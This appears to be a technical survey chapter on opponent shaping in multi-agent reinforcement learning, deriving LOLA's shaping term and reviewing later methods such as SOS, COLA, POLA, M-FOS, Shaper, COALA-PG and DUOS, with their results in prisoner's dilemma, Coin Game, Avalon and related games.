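When both sides adjust continuous quantities in small steps, the leader can account for the follower's response in each step. Suppose the leader chooses x and the follower chooses y. The follower wants to match the leader, so its payoff is −(y − x)²/2, and the leader's payoff is 2y − x²/2. If the leader treats y as fixed, moving x away from 0 only lowers its payoff, so it settles at x = 0. The follower then settles at y = 0, and both receive a payoff of 0.

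A leader that anticipates the response uses a different slope:

∂f/∂x + (dy/dx) × ∂f/∂y = −x + 1 × 2

Here f is the leader's payoff and dy/dx is the rate at which the follower's best response changes with x. The leader can calculate dy/dx from the second derivatives of the follower's payoff. The leader now moves to x = 2 and the follower matches it. The leader earns 2 instead of 0, and the follower still earns 0.

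Tanner Fiez, Benjamin Chasnov and Lillian Ratliff analysed this rule in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019, published in 2020). They proved that in zero-sum games, its only stable resting points are local Stackelberg equilibria, where no small change of x would help the leader once the follower has responded. If both sides take ordinary gradient steps, play can also settle at other points. The leader's rule converges if play starts close enough to a local Stackelberg equilibrium and the follower best-responds.

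The follower can also take gradient steps, as long as it adjusts much faster than the leader. Fiez and colleagues showed that play then still converges in the long run. For games that aren't zero-sum, they also bounded how long it takes to get near a stable equilibrium with high probability, again if play starts nearby. As in Zrnic and colleagues' model, the leader has to be the slower side, because it calculates its steps as if the follower had nearly finished responding. With LOLA, a method for learners that move at similar speeds, a learner anticipates only the other side's next step.

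## Differentiating through the learner's next update

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA as a way to steer a naive learner. The designer predicts the learner's next gradient step and chooses its own policy based on the payoff that policy will bring after the step.

### LOLA's extra term

Let θ be the parameters of the designer's policy and φ those of the learner's, with long-run payoffs V_D and V_L. The naive learner's next step is

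Δφ = η · ∂V_L/∂φ

A designer that treats the learner as fixed follows the slope of V_D(θ, φ). A LOLA designer follows the slope of V_D(θ, φ + Δφ), and it takes into account that Δφ itself depends on θ. If the learner's step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

V_D(θ, φ + Δφ) ≈ V_D(θ, φ) + Δφ · ∂V_D/∂φ

Differentiating this with respect to θ gives

∂V_D/∂θ + η · ∂²V_L/∂θ∂φ · ∂V_D/∂φ + η · ∂V_L/∂φ · ∂²V_D/∂θ∂φ

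The first term is the ordinary slope. The middle term, the shaping term, is the designer's gain from an increase in φ times the amount by which a change in θ strengthens the learner's own incentive to raise φ. It is positive when changing θ would shift the learner's next step in a direction that helps the designer. The last term accounts for how the learner's predicted step changes the designer's own slope. Foerster and colleagues left it out to concentrate on shaping, and later versions put it back.

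The matching game from the end of the previous section shows the size of the effect. The learner chooses y and earns −(y − x)²/2, and the designer chooses x and earns 2y − x²/2. Here ∂V_D/∂x is −x, ∂V_D/∂y is 2 and ∂²V_L/∂x∂y is 1. The last term is zero, so the LOLA designer follows the slope

−x + η × 1 × 2

With η = 0.1, LOLA settles at x = 0.2. The learner matches this value, and the designer earns 0.38. The designer would have earned 0 by treating the learner as fixed and 2 by anticipating its full response. LOLA captures only part of the possible gain because it accounts for only the learner's next step, which closes a tenth of the gap. The learner earns 0 in all three cases.

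A designer can also assume a larger η than the learner uses. The literature calls the assumed value the look-ahead rate, and it often determines where play ends up. Meta-learned shapers such as M-FOS, which the next section covers, look more than one step ahead.

In larger games nobody can calculate these slopes exactly, so Foerster and colleagues estimated them from batches of 4,000 sampled games. If the designer can't see φ, it can fit a model of the learner's policy to the learner's past actions and use the model's parameters in place of φ.

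### Early results

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in an iterated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The players used memory-one policies, with a separate probability of cooperating in the first round.

The shaping term favours reciprocity in this game. The designer gains when the learner cooperates more, and the learner's slope towards cooperation rises when the designer becomes more likely to cooperate after the learner has cooperated, or to punish defection. The shaping term is the product of these two effects, so it is positive for both changes in the designer's behaviour.

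Over 50 training runs with exact slopes, pairs of LOLA players averaged −1.06 per round and mostly learned tit-for-tat. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, which means they defected almost all the time. With sampled slopes, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17. Pairings of a LOLA player with a naive learner are more informative about steering, because LOLA assumes its opponent is a naive learner and in these pairings it is.

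| Designer | Learner | Designer's payoff | Learner's payoff | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 | −3.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2.82 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 | −2.08 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 | −2.31 |

When the designer switched from naive learning to LOLA, the designer gained 0.71 and the learner gained 0.45. The learner could then gain another half point by switching to LOLA too. A second-order LOLA designer, which assumes that the other side uses LOLA, did worse against a LOLA player than an ordinary LOLA designer did. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that there would be no arms race, but they tried only gradient-based ways of exploiting LOLA and left open whether a wider search would find a better one.

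In matching pennies, naive learners drifted towards predictable play and never settled. LOLA learners reached the equilibrium, where each player picks heads or tails with equal probability, 98.8 per cent of the time with exact gradients and 93.2 per cent with gradients estimated from samples.

The Coin Game was a harder test. Two players, red and blue, collect red and blue coins on a grid. Taking any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could reach, which earns nothing on average. LOLA players chose coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, or about 60 per cent when they had to infer each other's policies from behaviour.

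All this evidence is experimental. Foerster and colleagues proved neither that LOLA converges nor that it leads to cooperation.

### Two shapers on a tandem

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found a simple game in which LOLA makes both players worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle works well only if the forces nearly cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their payoffs are

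2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)²

Two naive riders settle wherever x + y = 1, and their payoffs then add up to 0.

At such a point each rider's own slope is zero, but LOLA's shaping term isn't. Each rider would gain if the other pushed less, and a naive partner eases off when the rider pushes harder. With η = 0.1, two LOLA riders therefore push on until x + y = 4/3, where they average −4/9 each. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant. In general, x + y settles at (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η), which is above 1 for any η below 1/4. With a larger η, the riders never settle unless they start at that value.

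If only one rider, the designer, uses LOLA, its partner does ease off, and the designer gains at the partner's expense. With η = 0.1, the total force settles at 1.125. From then on, the designer pushes 0.025 harder after every update and the naive learner pushes 0.025 less. The designer's payoff rises by 0.05 per update and the learner's falls by 0.05, without limit. Their combined payoff is −0.28, compared with 0 for two naive riders. LOLA therefore harms the naive learner in this game, although it helped the naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma.

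Removing the shaping term leaves a method called LookAhead, which predicts the learner's step but ignores its own influence on that step. LookAhead stays put at x + y = 1, but it mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues' Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) adds the shaping term back with a weight p between 0 and 1, which it resets at every step:

1. If the shaping term points against the LookAhead step, SOS lowers p until the term cancels at most a fixed fraction of that step.
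2. If the players' own slopes are nearly zero, SOS also limits p to the square of their combined length.

Suppose the riders are at x + y = 1.1 with η = 0.1. The LookAhead slope for each is −0.16 and the shaping term is 0.44, so under LOLA both would push harder. With Letcher and colleagues' settings, SOS uses p = 0.08. The slope is then about −0.12, so both riders ease off and x + y falls towards 1.

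The convergence theorem for SOS concerns stable fixed points, where every player's own slope is zero and a small departure doesn't create slopes that push play further away. (Formally, the matrix of second derivatives of the players' losses is positive semidefinite.) If this matrix is also invertible and the payoffs are smooth, SOS converges to the point from any start close enough to it, provided the step size is small enough. Letcher and colleagues also proved that with small steps SOS can come to rest only at a fixed point of the game, and that it almost never converges to a strict saddle, a fixed point with some escape direction, from a random start nearby.

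These guarantees are local. They don't cover whether play will come near a stable fixed point or which one it will reach, and that point may be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues made the second rule apply only very close to a fixed point, so that SOS would be less likely to settle at a poor one. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the tandem game, because the game's fixed points form a line and the matrix there is not invertible. The evidence for that game comes from 300 runs, in which the riders' average payoff ended at 0 with SOS and at −4/9 with LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA did.

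### Players that model each other correctly

When two LOLA players play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Several researchers suspected that this mistake caused LOLA's arrogance. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) tested the idea by working out what happens when both players predict each other's updates correctly.

One approach is to keep raising the order of LOLA, so that each player assumes the other is one order below it. If the updates converge, the players predict each other correctly in the limit. But the updates may not converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the predicted steps roughly double in size with each order.

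Willi and colleagues instead wrote down the condition directly. If f is the designer's update and g is the learner's, then the two are consistent when

f = η · ∂V_D(θ, φ + g)/∂θ and g = η · ∂V_L(θ + f, φ)/∂φ

for every θ and φ. Their method, COLA, trains two neural networks to satisfy these equations as closely as possible and then uses the networks to update the players. It needs only second derivatives, whereas each extra order of LOLA needs a higher one.

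Making the updates consistent did not remove the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that with a step size of 1, the tandem game has a consistent pair of updates that moves the riders away from every stable fixed point. For any step size, a linear consistent pair can preserve at most one of these points. The arrogance therefore comes from shaping itself, even when each rider predicts the other correctly.

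Consistent players tolerate large steps better. Suppose one player wants the product xy to be high and the other wants it to be low. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With a step size of 1, each LOLA update moves (x, y) 41 per cent further from the equilibrium, while a linear consistent update moves it 53 per cent closer. Willi and colleagues proved that linear consistent updates converge in this game from any start and with any step size, while LOLA and SOS diverge for step sizes above 1. The proof covers only this game.

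The remaining evidence for COLA comes from experiments, whose results depended heavily on the look-ahead rate. In one game, a proposer offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and the other player can reject the unfair split, leaving both with nothing. Every method learned the unfair split at a low rate, while only COLA consistently learned the fair one at a high rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, every method defected at a low rate. At a high rate, COLA came close to the best total payoff with a noisy version of tit-for-tat, although its networks were still far from solving the consistency equations.

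### The same policy written in two ways

LOLA's gradient steps depend on how the programmer parameterises the policies. Suppose the learner's log-odds of cooperating are c × φ, where φ is the parameter it learns and c is a fixed constant. One gradient step on φ changes the log-odds by an amount proportional to c². Doubling c leaves the set of possible policies unchanged but makes each step change the log-odds by four times as much. A designer that knows the learner only from its behaviour can't tell which value of c to assume, so its prediction of the learner's next update is partly arbitrary.

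The way policies are parameterized can change the outcome players reach as well as how fast they reach it. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) rewrote the prisoner's dilemma policies so that one parameter raised a player's log-odds of cooperating after being exploited and lowered them twice as much in every other situation. The players could still express every policy they could before, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. LOLA also often ended in defection when neural networks represented the policies.

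Zhao and colleagues' alternative, POLA, measures steps by changes in behaviour. The designer picks the new policy θ′ that maximises

V_D(θ′, r(θ′)) − β · D(θ, θ′)

where D measures how differently the old and new policies behave, and β sets the penalty for changing. The learner's predicted reply r(θ′) maximises its own payoff against θ′, minus a similar penalty. LOLA is what remains after replacing both payoffs with straight-line approximations and measuring distance between parameters.

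If both maximisations have unique solutions, POLA's update gives the same new behaviour however the programmer wrote the policies. This invariance theorem doesn't show that POLA converges. Solving the maximisations exactly is usually impractical, so the working versions approximate them with repeated gradient steps and are only roughly invariant. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, these versions learned to reciprocate more reliably than LOLA, including when each player had to infer the other's policy.

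### Steering through estimated values

Differentiating through a learner's update is expensive when the learner is a large neural network, and the designer needs the network's parameters or a good substitute. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoided both problems by modelling how the learner chooses its actions. They assume that it plays action b in situation s with probability

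proportional to exp(Q(s, b))

where Q(s, b) is the long-run payoff it can expect after that action. This payoff depends on how the designer will respond, so the designer can change the learner's behaviour by changing its own policy. If cooperating is worth 1 point less to the learner than defecting, the learner cooperates with probability 0.27. If the designer reciprocates enough to make cooperating worth 1 point more, the probability rises to 0.73.

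The designer estimates Q from sampled games and adds a term to its usual gradient for how its policy affects these estimates. It needs the learner's value estimates or must make its own, but it doesn't need second derivatives. In the Coin Game, LOQA players earned an average reward of 0.3 against each other, close to the 0.35 earned by two players that always cooperate. Against a player that always defects, they averaged −0.05. Training took two hours, compared with eight for POLA.

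Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified the shaping term further. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Their designer adjusts the probability of each of its actions in proportion to

(discounted sum of its own past advantages) × (the learner's advantage from the current action)

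| | Current action helps the learner | Current action hurts the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Play has gone well for the designer so far | Raise its probability | Lower its probability |
| Play has gone badly for the designer so far | Lower its probability | Raise its probability |

The designer thus learns to repay help with help and harm with harm. Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as theirs apart from a scaling factor, and that LOLA's has a similar form if the learner's policy is parameterised in a certain way. They also proved that their term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't push players away from one they have reached, but they did not prove that players reach one.

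The method works in much larger games because it needs only quantities that ordinary reinforcement learning estimates. In Commons Harvest, seven players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the best of ten agents trained with the method scored 1.63, and the best rival method scored 0.94.

In the experiments on LOQA and Advantage Alignment, the agents trained mostly against copies of themselves, and the researchers froze the policies before testing them against others. The results show that shaping during training produces agents that reciprocate well, but they don't show directly how well a designer can steer an independent learner.

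Part of the cooperation may also come from a bias in the estimated advantages. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. They point out that an agent's value estimates lag behind while its policy improves, so its recent actions look better than average. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average, and the shaping term acts as if the agent cared about the other players' payoffs. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but it may keep the agents from settling into defection early in training.

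In the simulation, Advantage Alignment produced the highest total wealth and spent less on mitigation than the other methods, while reaching the same final climate risk. It still worked with up to ten agents. Agents trained directly on the sum of everyone's rewards did worse once there were more than four, probably because the effect of each agent's actions was hard to isolate from the total. The researchers first had to make mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original version to turn the simulation into a real social dilemma.

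### Steering what the learner believes

A learner can also update its beliefs during a game while its policy stays the same. In hidden-role games such as Avalon, a few spies try to sabotage a group whose other members don't know who the spies are. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, assume that each observer updates its beliefs about the designer's role by Bayes' rule:

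new belief in role z ∝ old belief in z × probability that a player with role z would take this action

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the designer is a spy. The designer then takes an action that spies take 20 per cent of the time and loyal players take 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the observer's suspicion falls to 25 per cent. The 20 and 60 per cent figures come from the designer's policy, so the designer can calculate how changing that policy would alter the observer's beliefs several actions later.

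The designer also learns to estimate how valuable each set of the learner's beliefs is to it, and adds the resulting gradient to its usual update. LOLA has the same structure but uses the learner's parameters instead of its beliefs. Beliefs about a few roles take only a few numbers, so using beliefs requires much less computation. The game's rewards determine whether the designer learns to reveal or hide its role.

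In Avalon, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning won 34 per cent of games, and agents always rewarded for deception won 24 per cent. Agents trained by differentiating through three belief updates won 42 per cent. Modelling each observer's view separately raised the win rate to 56 per cent with a single update. The evidence from the other games is weaker. In Rescue-the-General, agents that looked three updates ahead won 21 per cent of games, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary learning, but with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Agents that looked five updates ahead won only 7 per cent. There was no clear gain in a multiplayer version of the Coin Game.

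Sane and colleagues proved a bound on the error in the designer's slope when the designer misjudges what observers see. The bound can grow with the square of the number of updates, and grows sharply when observers are almost certain of a role. It does not guarantee convergence. The observers also trained alongside the designer, so these win rates may not carry over to unfamiliar players.

### Choosing rewards in the same way

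The same derivation works for a designer that hands out rewards instead of playing. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, gave this role to a planning agent that can reward or punish several naive learners after seeing their actions. It wants to maximise W, the learners' total payoff before these transfers. Let ψ be the parameters of its reward scheme, and let Pᵢ be what learner i expects to receive from it. W depends on ψ only through the learners' behaviour, so the ordinary slope is zero and only the shaping term is left:

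slope for ψ = Σᵢ η · ∂²Pᵢ/∂ψ∂φᵢ · ∂W/∂φᵢ

In an example one-round prisoner's dilemma, each learner gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Learner i cooperates with probability φᵢ. Raising φᵢ by a small amount lowers the learner's payoff by that amount and raises W by twice as much. If the planner pays c for cooperating, the learner's slope is c − 1. Each unit of c adds 1 to that slope, so with two learners the planner's slope is 2 × η × 1 × 2 = 4η. This slope is positive, so the planner keeps raising c, and once c passes 1 both learners start moving towards cooperation.

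This formula places no limit on the planner's rewards and punishments. Baumann and colleagues therefore capped each one at 3 points and subtracted a small penalty for using them. With these limits, two learners reached high rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt. Without the planner, they did not do so in any of the three games.

The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once most actions were cooperative, punishing the rare defection took smaller transfers than rewarding every cooperator, so the planner stopped giving rewards. Its transfers then shrank towards zero because there were few defections left to punish. In some games, cooperation continued after Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off, but in others it needed continued intervention. This fits the payoffs, since a learner gains by leaving mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma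 but not in the stag hunt. All these results are experimental, whereas the payment schemes for no-regret learners have proven bounds on cost and convergence.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let the players reward one another. Each player has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function with parameters ψ, which it trains only for its effect on the player's own payoff from the game. The training alternates between two levels:

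1. All players complete an episode with their current policies and incentives.
2. Each recipient takes a gradient step on its payoff plus the incentives it received, which changes its parameters from φ to φ̂.
3. All players complete another episode with the new policies.
4. Each payer changes ψ in the direction ∂φ̂/∂ψ · ∂V_D/∂φ̂, with a correction for the cost of the incentives it gave in step 1.

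LOLA predicts a step that the learner hasn't taken yet. Here the payer waits for the recipient's actual step and measures the result. Yang and colleagues found this less noisy and more effective than a version that didn't wait. They also showed that a player that can't see the others' parameters can use a fitted model of the others instead.

In the simplest version of Yang and colleagues' Escape Room game, one player loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Any incentive above 1 point makes pulling the lever worthwhile. Ordinary reinforcement learners never earned a positive payoff, and they still struggled when given an extra action for rewarding each other. Giving a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, but ordinary training credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. Players with trained incentive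 functions consistently reached the best outcome.

Yang and colleagues also proved that two such players converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without memory, if they use exact gradients. The theorem doesn't extend to larger games, where the evidence is again experimental.

The most complex of these was Cleanup, where players divide their time between cleaning a river and picking the apples that grow when it is clean. Yang and colleagues used a restricted version, in which apples grow back quickly and players always face one way. Their players found a nearly optimal division of labour, while ordinary actor-critic learners did not. But *D3C* (2020) reports that a standard actor-critic method also came close to the best total payoff in this version, so success there doesn't show that the players needed incentives. *D3C* also notes that the main method requires each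 payer to know every other player's policy, incentive function and returns, which makes it hard to use with many players.

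## Shaping a whole course of learning

LOLA predicts only the learner's next step. A designer that looks further ahead can give up payoff over many updates and recover it later, as the seller and the employer did. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained a neural network to do this by trial and error. Their method, M-FOS, works without the learner's update rule or its derivatives, but needs a lot of practice with learners of the same kind.

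### A game whose moves are whole episodes

M-FOS treats the learner's entire course of learning as one long game, called the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a complete episode of the ordinary game:

1. The state is the pair of policies that the designer and the learner used in the last episode.
2. The designer's action is its policy for the next episode. While the designer chooses, the learner makes its own update based on the last episode.
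3. The reward is the designer's payoff in the next episode, and the two new policies become the next state.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer's network reads both players' cooperation probabilities and outputs new ones for the designer. Each run lasts 100 learner updates, and the next run starts with a new learner that has a random policy. The designer's network changes only between runs, to raise its total payoff over a run, and each change uses a batch of 4,096 runs. Deng and colleagues' designer also moved a learner through a space of states, but it knew in advance how each move would change the state, whereas M-FOS has to learn this from experience.

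The table gives average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

| Designer | Learner | Designer's payoff | Learner's payoff | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 | −2.82 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |
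| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −2.82 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |

The naive learner did better against LOLA than against another naive learner, but worse against M-FOS. A player that always defects gets at least −2 per round whatever its opponent does, so the naive learner would have earned more against M-FOS by never cooperating, and its regret was at least 0.14 per round. No designer could hold a no-regret learner below −2 for long, so M-FOS is exploiting a weakness specific to learners that take one gradient step at a time.

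Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner mostly cooperates, then switches back and forth between an extortion-like policy and defection. The switching works because the learner is always adjusting to the policy M-FOS has just dropped. To check this explanation, they trained M-FOS against a learner that sees M-FOS's next policy and plays close to a best response to it. Switching no longer helped, and M-FOS settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion, earning −0.71.

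The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each pairing. A genetic algorithm found the policy that exploits LOLA, but with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the two players cooperated and got about −1.03 each.

The starting policy can also matter. In Chicken, each player either swerves or drives straight, and both lose 100 if they crash. LOLA tends to commit to driving straight after its first update, so M-FOS, which started from a random policy, had to swerve and averaged −0.94. When M-FOS could also learn its starting policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

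### What the designer has to remember

M-FOS needs two networks for larger games, one to choose how to play and one to play. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a single network in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They first distinguished history from context, both of which a designer may need to remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which the designer needs for policies such as tit-for-tat. Context is how the learner's behaviour has changed from one episode to the next, which shows how it learns.

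The Shaper method uses a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from one move to the next. This memory persists between episodes and resets only when a new learner arrives, so it holds both history and context. In M-FOS, the context covers only the last episode.

*The Good Shepherd* (2022) doesn't use this memory. Its designer picks one policy, which depends on at most the previous round, and keeps it throughout the learner's training. This amounts to a Stackelberg commitment to a policy instead of an action. Khan and colleagues compared how all three designers performed against naive learners trained with PPO.

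| Designer | Prisoner's dilemma: designer | Prisoner's dilemma: learner | Together | Matching pennies: designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −2.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| *The Good Shepherd* | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | −2.9 | 0.8 |
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.9 | 0.9 |

Apart from rounding, averages of −0.1 for the designer and −2.8 for the learner are possible only if the learner cooperates in every round while the designer defects in nine rounds out of ten. The learner would have earned at least 0.8 more per round by always defecting. Shaper earned 0.9 more per round than the designer with a fixed policy, and its learner earned 1.5 less.

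In matching pennies, a fixed policy can't earn more than 0 once the learner has found its best response. A designer with memory can change its play as the learner adapts, much like the designer that collected active surplus from Hedge by anticipating its next move.

Two further tests show when context matters. In the first, the learner in the prisoner's dilemma stopped updating after two episodes, so the best plan was then to stop steering and exploit its fixed policy. Shaper detected the change and averaged −0.8, while a version whose memory reset after every episode averaged −1.25. In the second, which used matching pennies, the same reset cut the designer's payoff from 0.5 to 0 when episodes were very short. It made no difference when episodes lasted 100 rounds, because the designer had time to work out the learner's current policy from history alone.

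Shaping helped both players in a larger game, in which players walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact. A player's coins set its probability of cooperating in a round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates 25 per cent of the time. Two naive learners earned 5.6 each per episode. The designer earned 22.4 and the learner 21.5 with Shaper, compared with 15.5 and 23.9 with M-FOS.

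Shaper achieved this partly by controlling what the learner could try. In the first 20 episodes, it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins. The learner was left with cooperate coins, earned some reward from them, and came to prefer them. This resembles blocking feedback, except that Shaper removes the opportunity to act rather than the result of the action.

A designer that takes everything can also stop a learner from learning. In the Coin Game, experienced designers reached the coins before beginners could, so a high score might reflect skill rather than steering. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the learner can still learn against a skilled player that isn't trying to shape it. They also found that positions in the Coin Game often reveal earlier moves, which is why the designer from *The Good Shepherd* matched Shaper there without memory. Earlier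 successes in the Coin Game are therefore weak evidence for long-term shaping.

### When extortion turns into cooperation

Two M-FOS players cooperated with each other only after each had trained first against naive learners and then, more and more often, against another M-FOS player. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues explained why this schedule works. They call an agent learning-aware if it sees its partner across several of the partner's updates and trains on its own total payoff across them.

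In experiments with exact gradients in the prisoner's dilemma, a learning-aware agent learned to extort naive learners, even when it started out always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation.

Press and Dyson's relation suggests why. An extortionist ties its score to its partner's, so the two rise and fall together. In the version from the first section, mutual defection gives the pair a total of 2 per round and every other outcome gives at least 5. Any cooperation by the partner therefore raises the pair's total, and with it the partner's score. Two copies of the factor-3 policy end up defecting forever, since neither cooperates after mutual defection. But each would gain by cooperating a little more, so each gives the other a reason to become less extortionate.

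A group made up only of learning-aware agents never learns to cooperate if they all start by defecting. None of them sees a partner learn within the period it observes, so they have no evidence that reciprocating would increase their reward. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, such groups stayed at mutual defection, while groups that also contained naive learners reached robust cooperation. The learning-aware agents moved away from defection because they played against naive learners, and away from extortion because they also played against one another. The same reasoning explains why LOLA players cooperate when they look a few steps ahead but try to extort each other when they look many steps ahead.

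Without exact gradients, a designer has to work out which of its moves influenced the learner. This is difficult because a learner usually averages over many parallel games before it updates. Suppose the learner averages over 16 games. By cooperating once in one of them, the designer loses 1 point but shifts the learner's policy slightly, and later gets an extra 0.1 points in each of the 16 games. The move gains 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 points overall. If the designer is trained with a method that credits the move only with what follows in the same game, the calculated gain is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 points, and the designer learns to defect.

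COALA-PG, a method from Meulemans and colleagues, counts the later payoffs from all the games. Agents trained with it in a mixed group learned to extort naive learners and cooperate with one another, without being told which kind of partner they faced. When the same network was trained with the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group ended up defecting.

They also tested a two-player version of Cleanup in which players can temporarily freeze each other. The designer exploited the naive learner, which did more than its share of the cleaning. But the learner also froze its partner less often and earned more than it did with designers trained by the other methods.

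### Learning within an episode

Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without dividing agents into naive learners and learning-aware ones. Their agents are sequence models, networks that choose each move based on the whole episode so far. Such a model can adapt to its partner during an episode while its weights stay fixed. It can therefore play both roles, because others can steer its behaviour within an episode and training can adjust its weights so that it steers others.

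The agents play episodes of 100 rounds. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed partners with randomly chosen memory-one policies. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has and must infer this from play. Agents trained in this mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other, both with an ordinary actor-critic method and with one that first trains a model to predict play and then favours actions with high predicted payoffs.

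Weis and colleagues then rebuilt the process in three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed partners. It learned to identify a new partner during an episode and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted.
3. They trained two such extortionists against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within episodes, and updates to their weights then reinforced the change.

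They also removed one part of the set-up at a time. When agents trained only against other learning agents, they had no varied partners to identify and ended in mutual defection. Agents also ended in defection when the pool stayed mixed but each was told its partner's policy, or that its partner was another learner, so that it no longer had to work this out from play.

The ablations are good evidence that cooperation in this experiment depends on having to infer who the partner is. But the evidence comes from one game, and the random partners are an unusually convenient population. They react to the agent's moves but never learn, so the agent can find the best response to each by trial and error. By contrast, a pool of partners that always defected would give the agent little reason to adapt.

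### An update rule that reads only its own experience

M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG store everything the designer has learned about steering in a network that chooses policies or moves. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an update rule for the designer. Its method, DUOS, starts each life with a random policy and improves it after every match of 20 rounds.

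For each possible outcome of the previous round, DUOS records how often it occurred, how often the opponent then cooperated, its own probability of cooperating and its average payoff. A recurrent network uses these records and the designer's payoff matrix to adjust the designer's log-odds of cooperating. After training, DUOS has no access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or update rule.

During training, Lee and colleagues added random noise to these changes and reinforced the ones that led to higher payoffs over the rest of the life. Of DUOS's opponents, 40 per cent were copies of itself, 40 per cent were naive learners, and the rest were players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma results over lives of 50 matches, using the payoffs from the first section (3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection).

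| DUOS against | DUOS | Opponent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 | 4.86 |
| Naive learner, with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start | 1.42 | 1.15 | 2.57 |
| Copy of DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 | 5.86 |
| Shaper | 1.93 | 2.13 | 4.06 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.73 |

In the second row, the naive learner cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds by the last match, and DUOS in only 16 per cent. As a control, Lee and colleagues replayed each life with DUOS's final policy in place from the first match, and the same learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds at the end. The learner's cooperation therefore came from the order in which DUOS changed its behaviour, and the final policy works only on a learner that has already learned to cooperate.

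The cooperation between copies of DUOS needs a more cautious interpretation. When DUOS trained against itself, each copy was rewarded with the average of the two payoffs, which directly encourages mutual cooperation. This is a reasonable way to find a rule that does well when everyone uses it, but it doesn't show that two designers with separate interests would also cooperate.

In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, DUOS had the highest average score, 2.18, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. It came second in matching pennies, third in Chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in the stag hunt. Only four methods played all five games, and with scores in each game scaled from 0 to 1, DUOS averaged 0.82, Shaper 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and the naive learner 0.39. However, DUOS's rule in the Coin Game was almost identical to an ordinary reinforcement learning update, so its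 score there provides no evidence about shaping.

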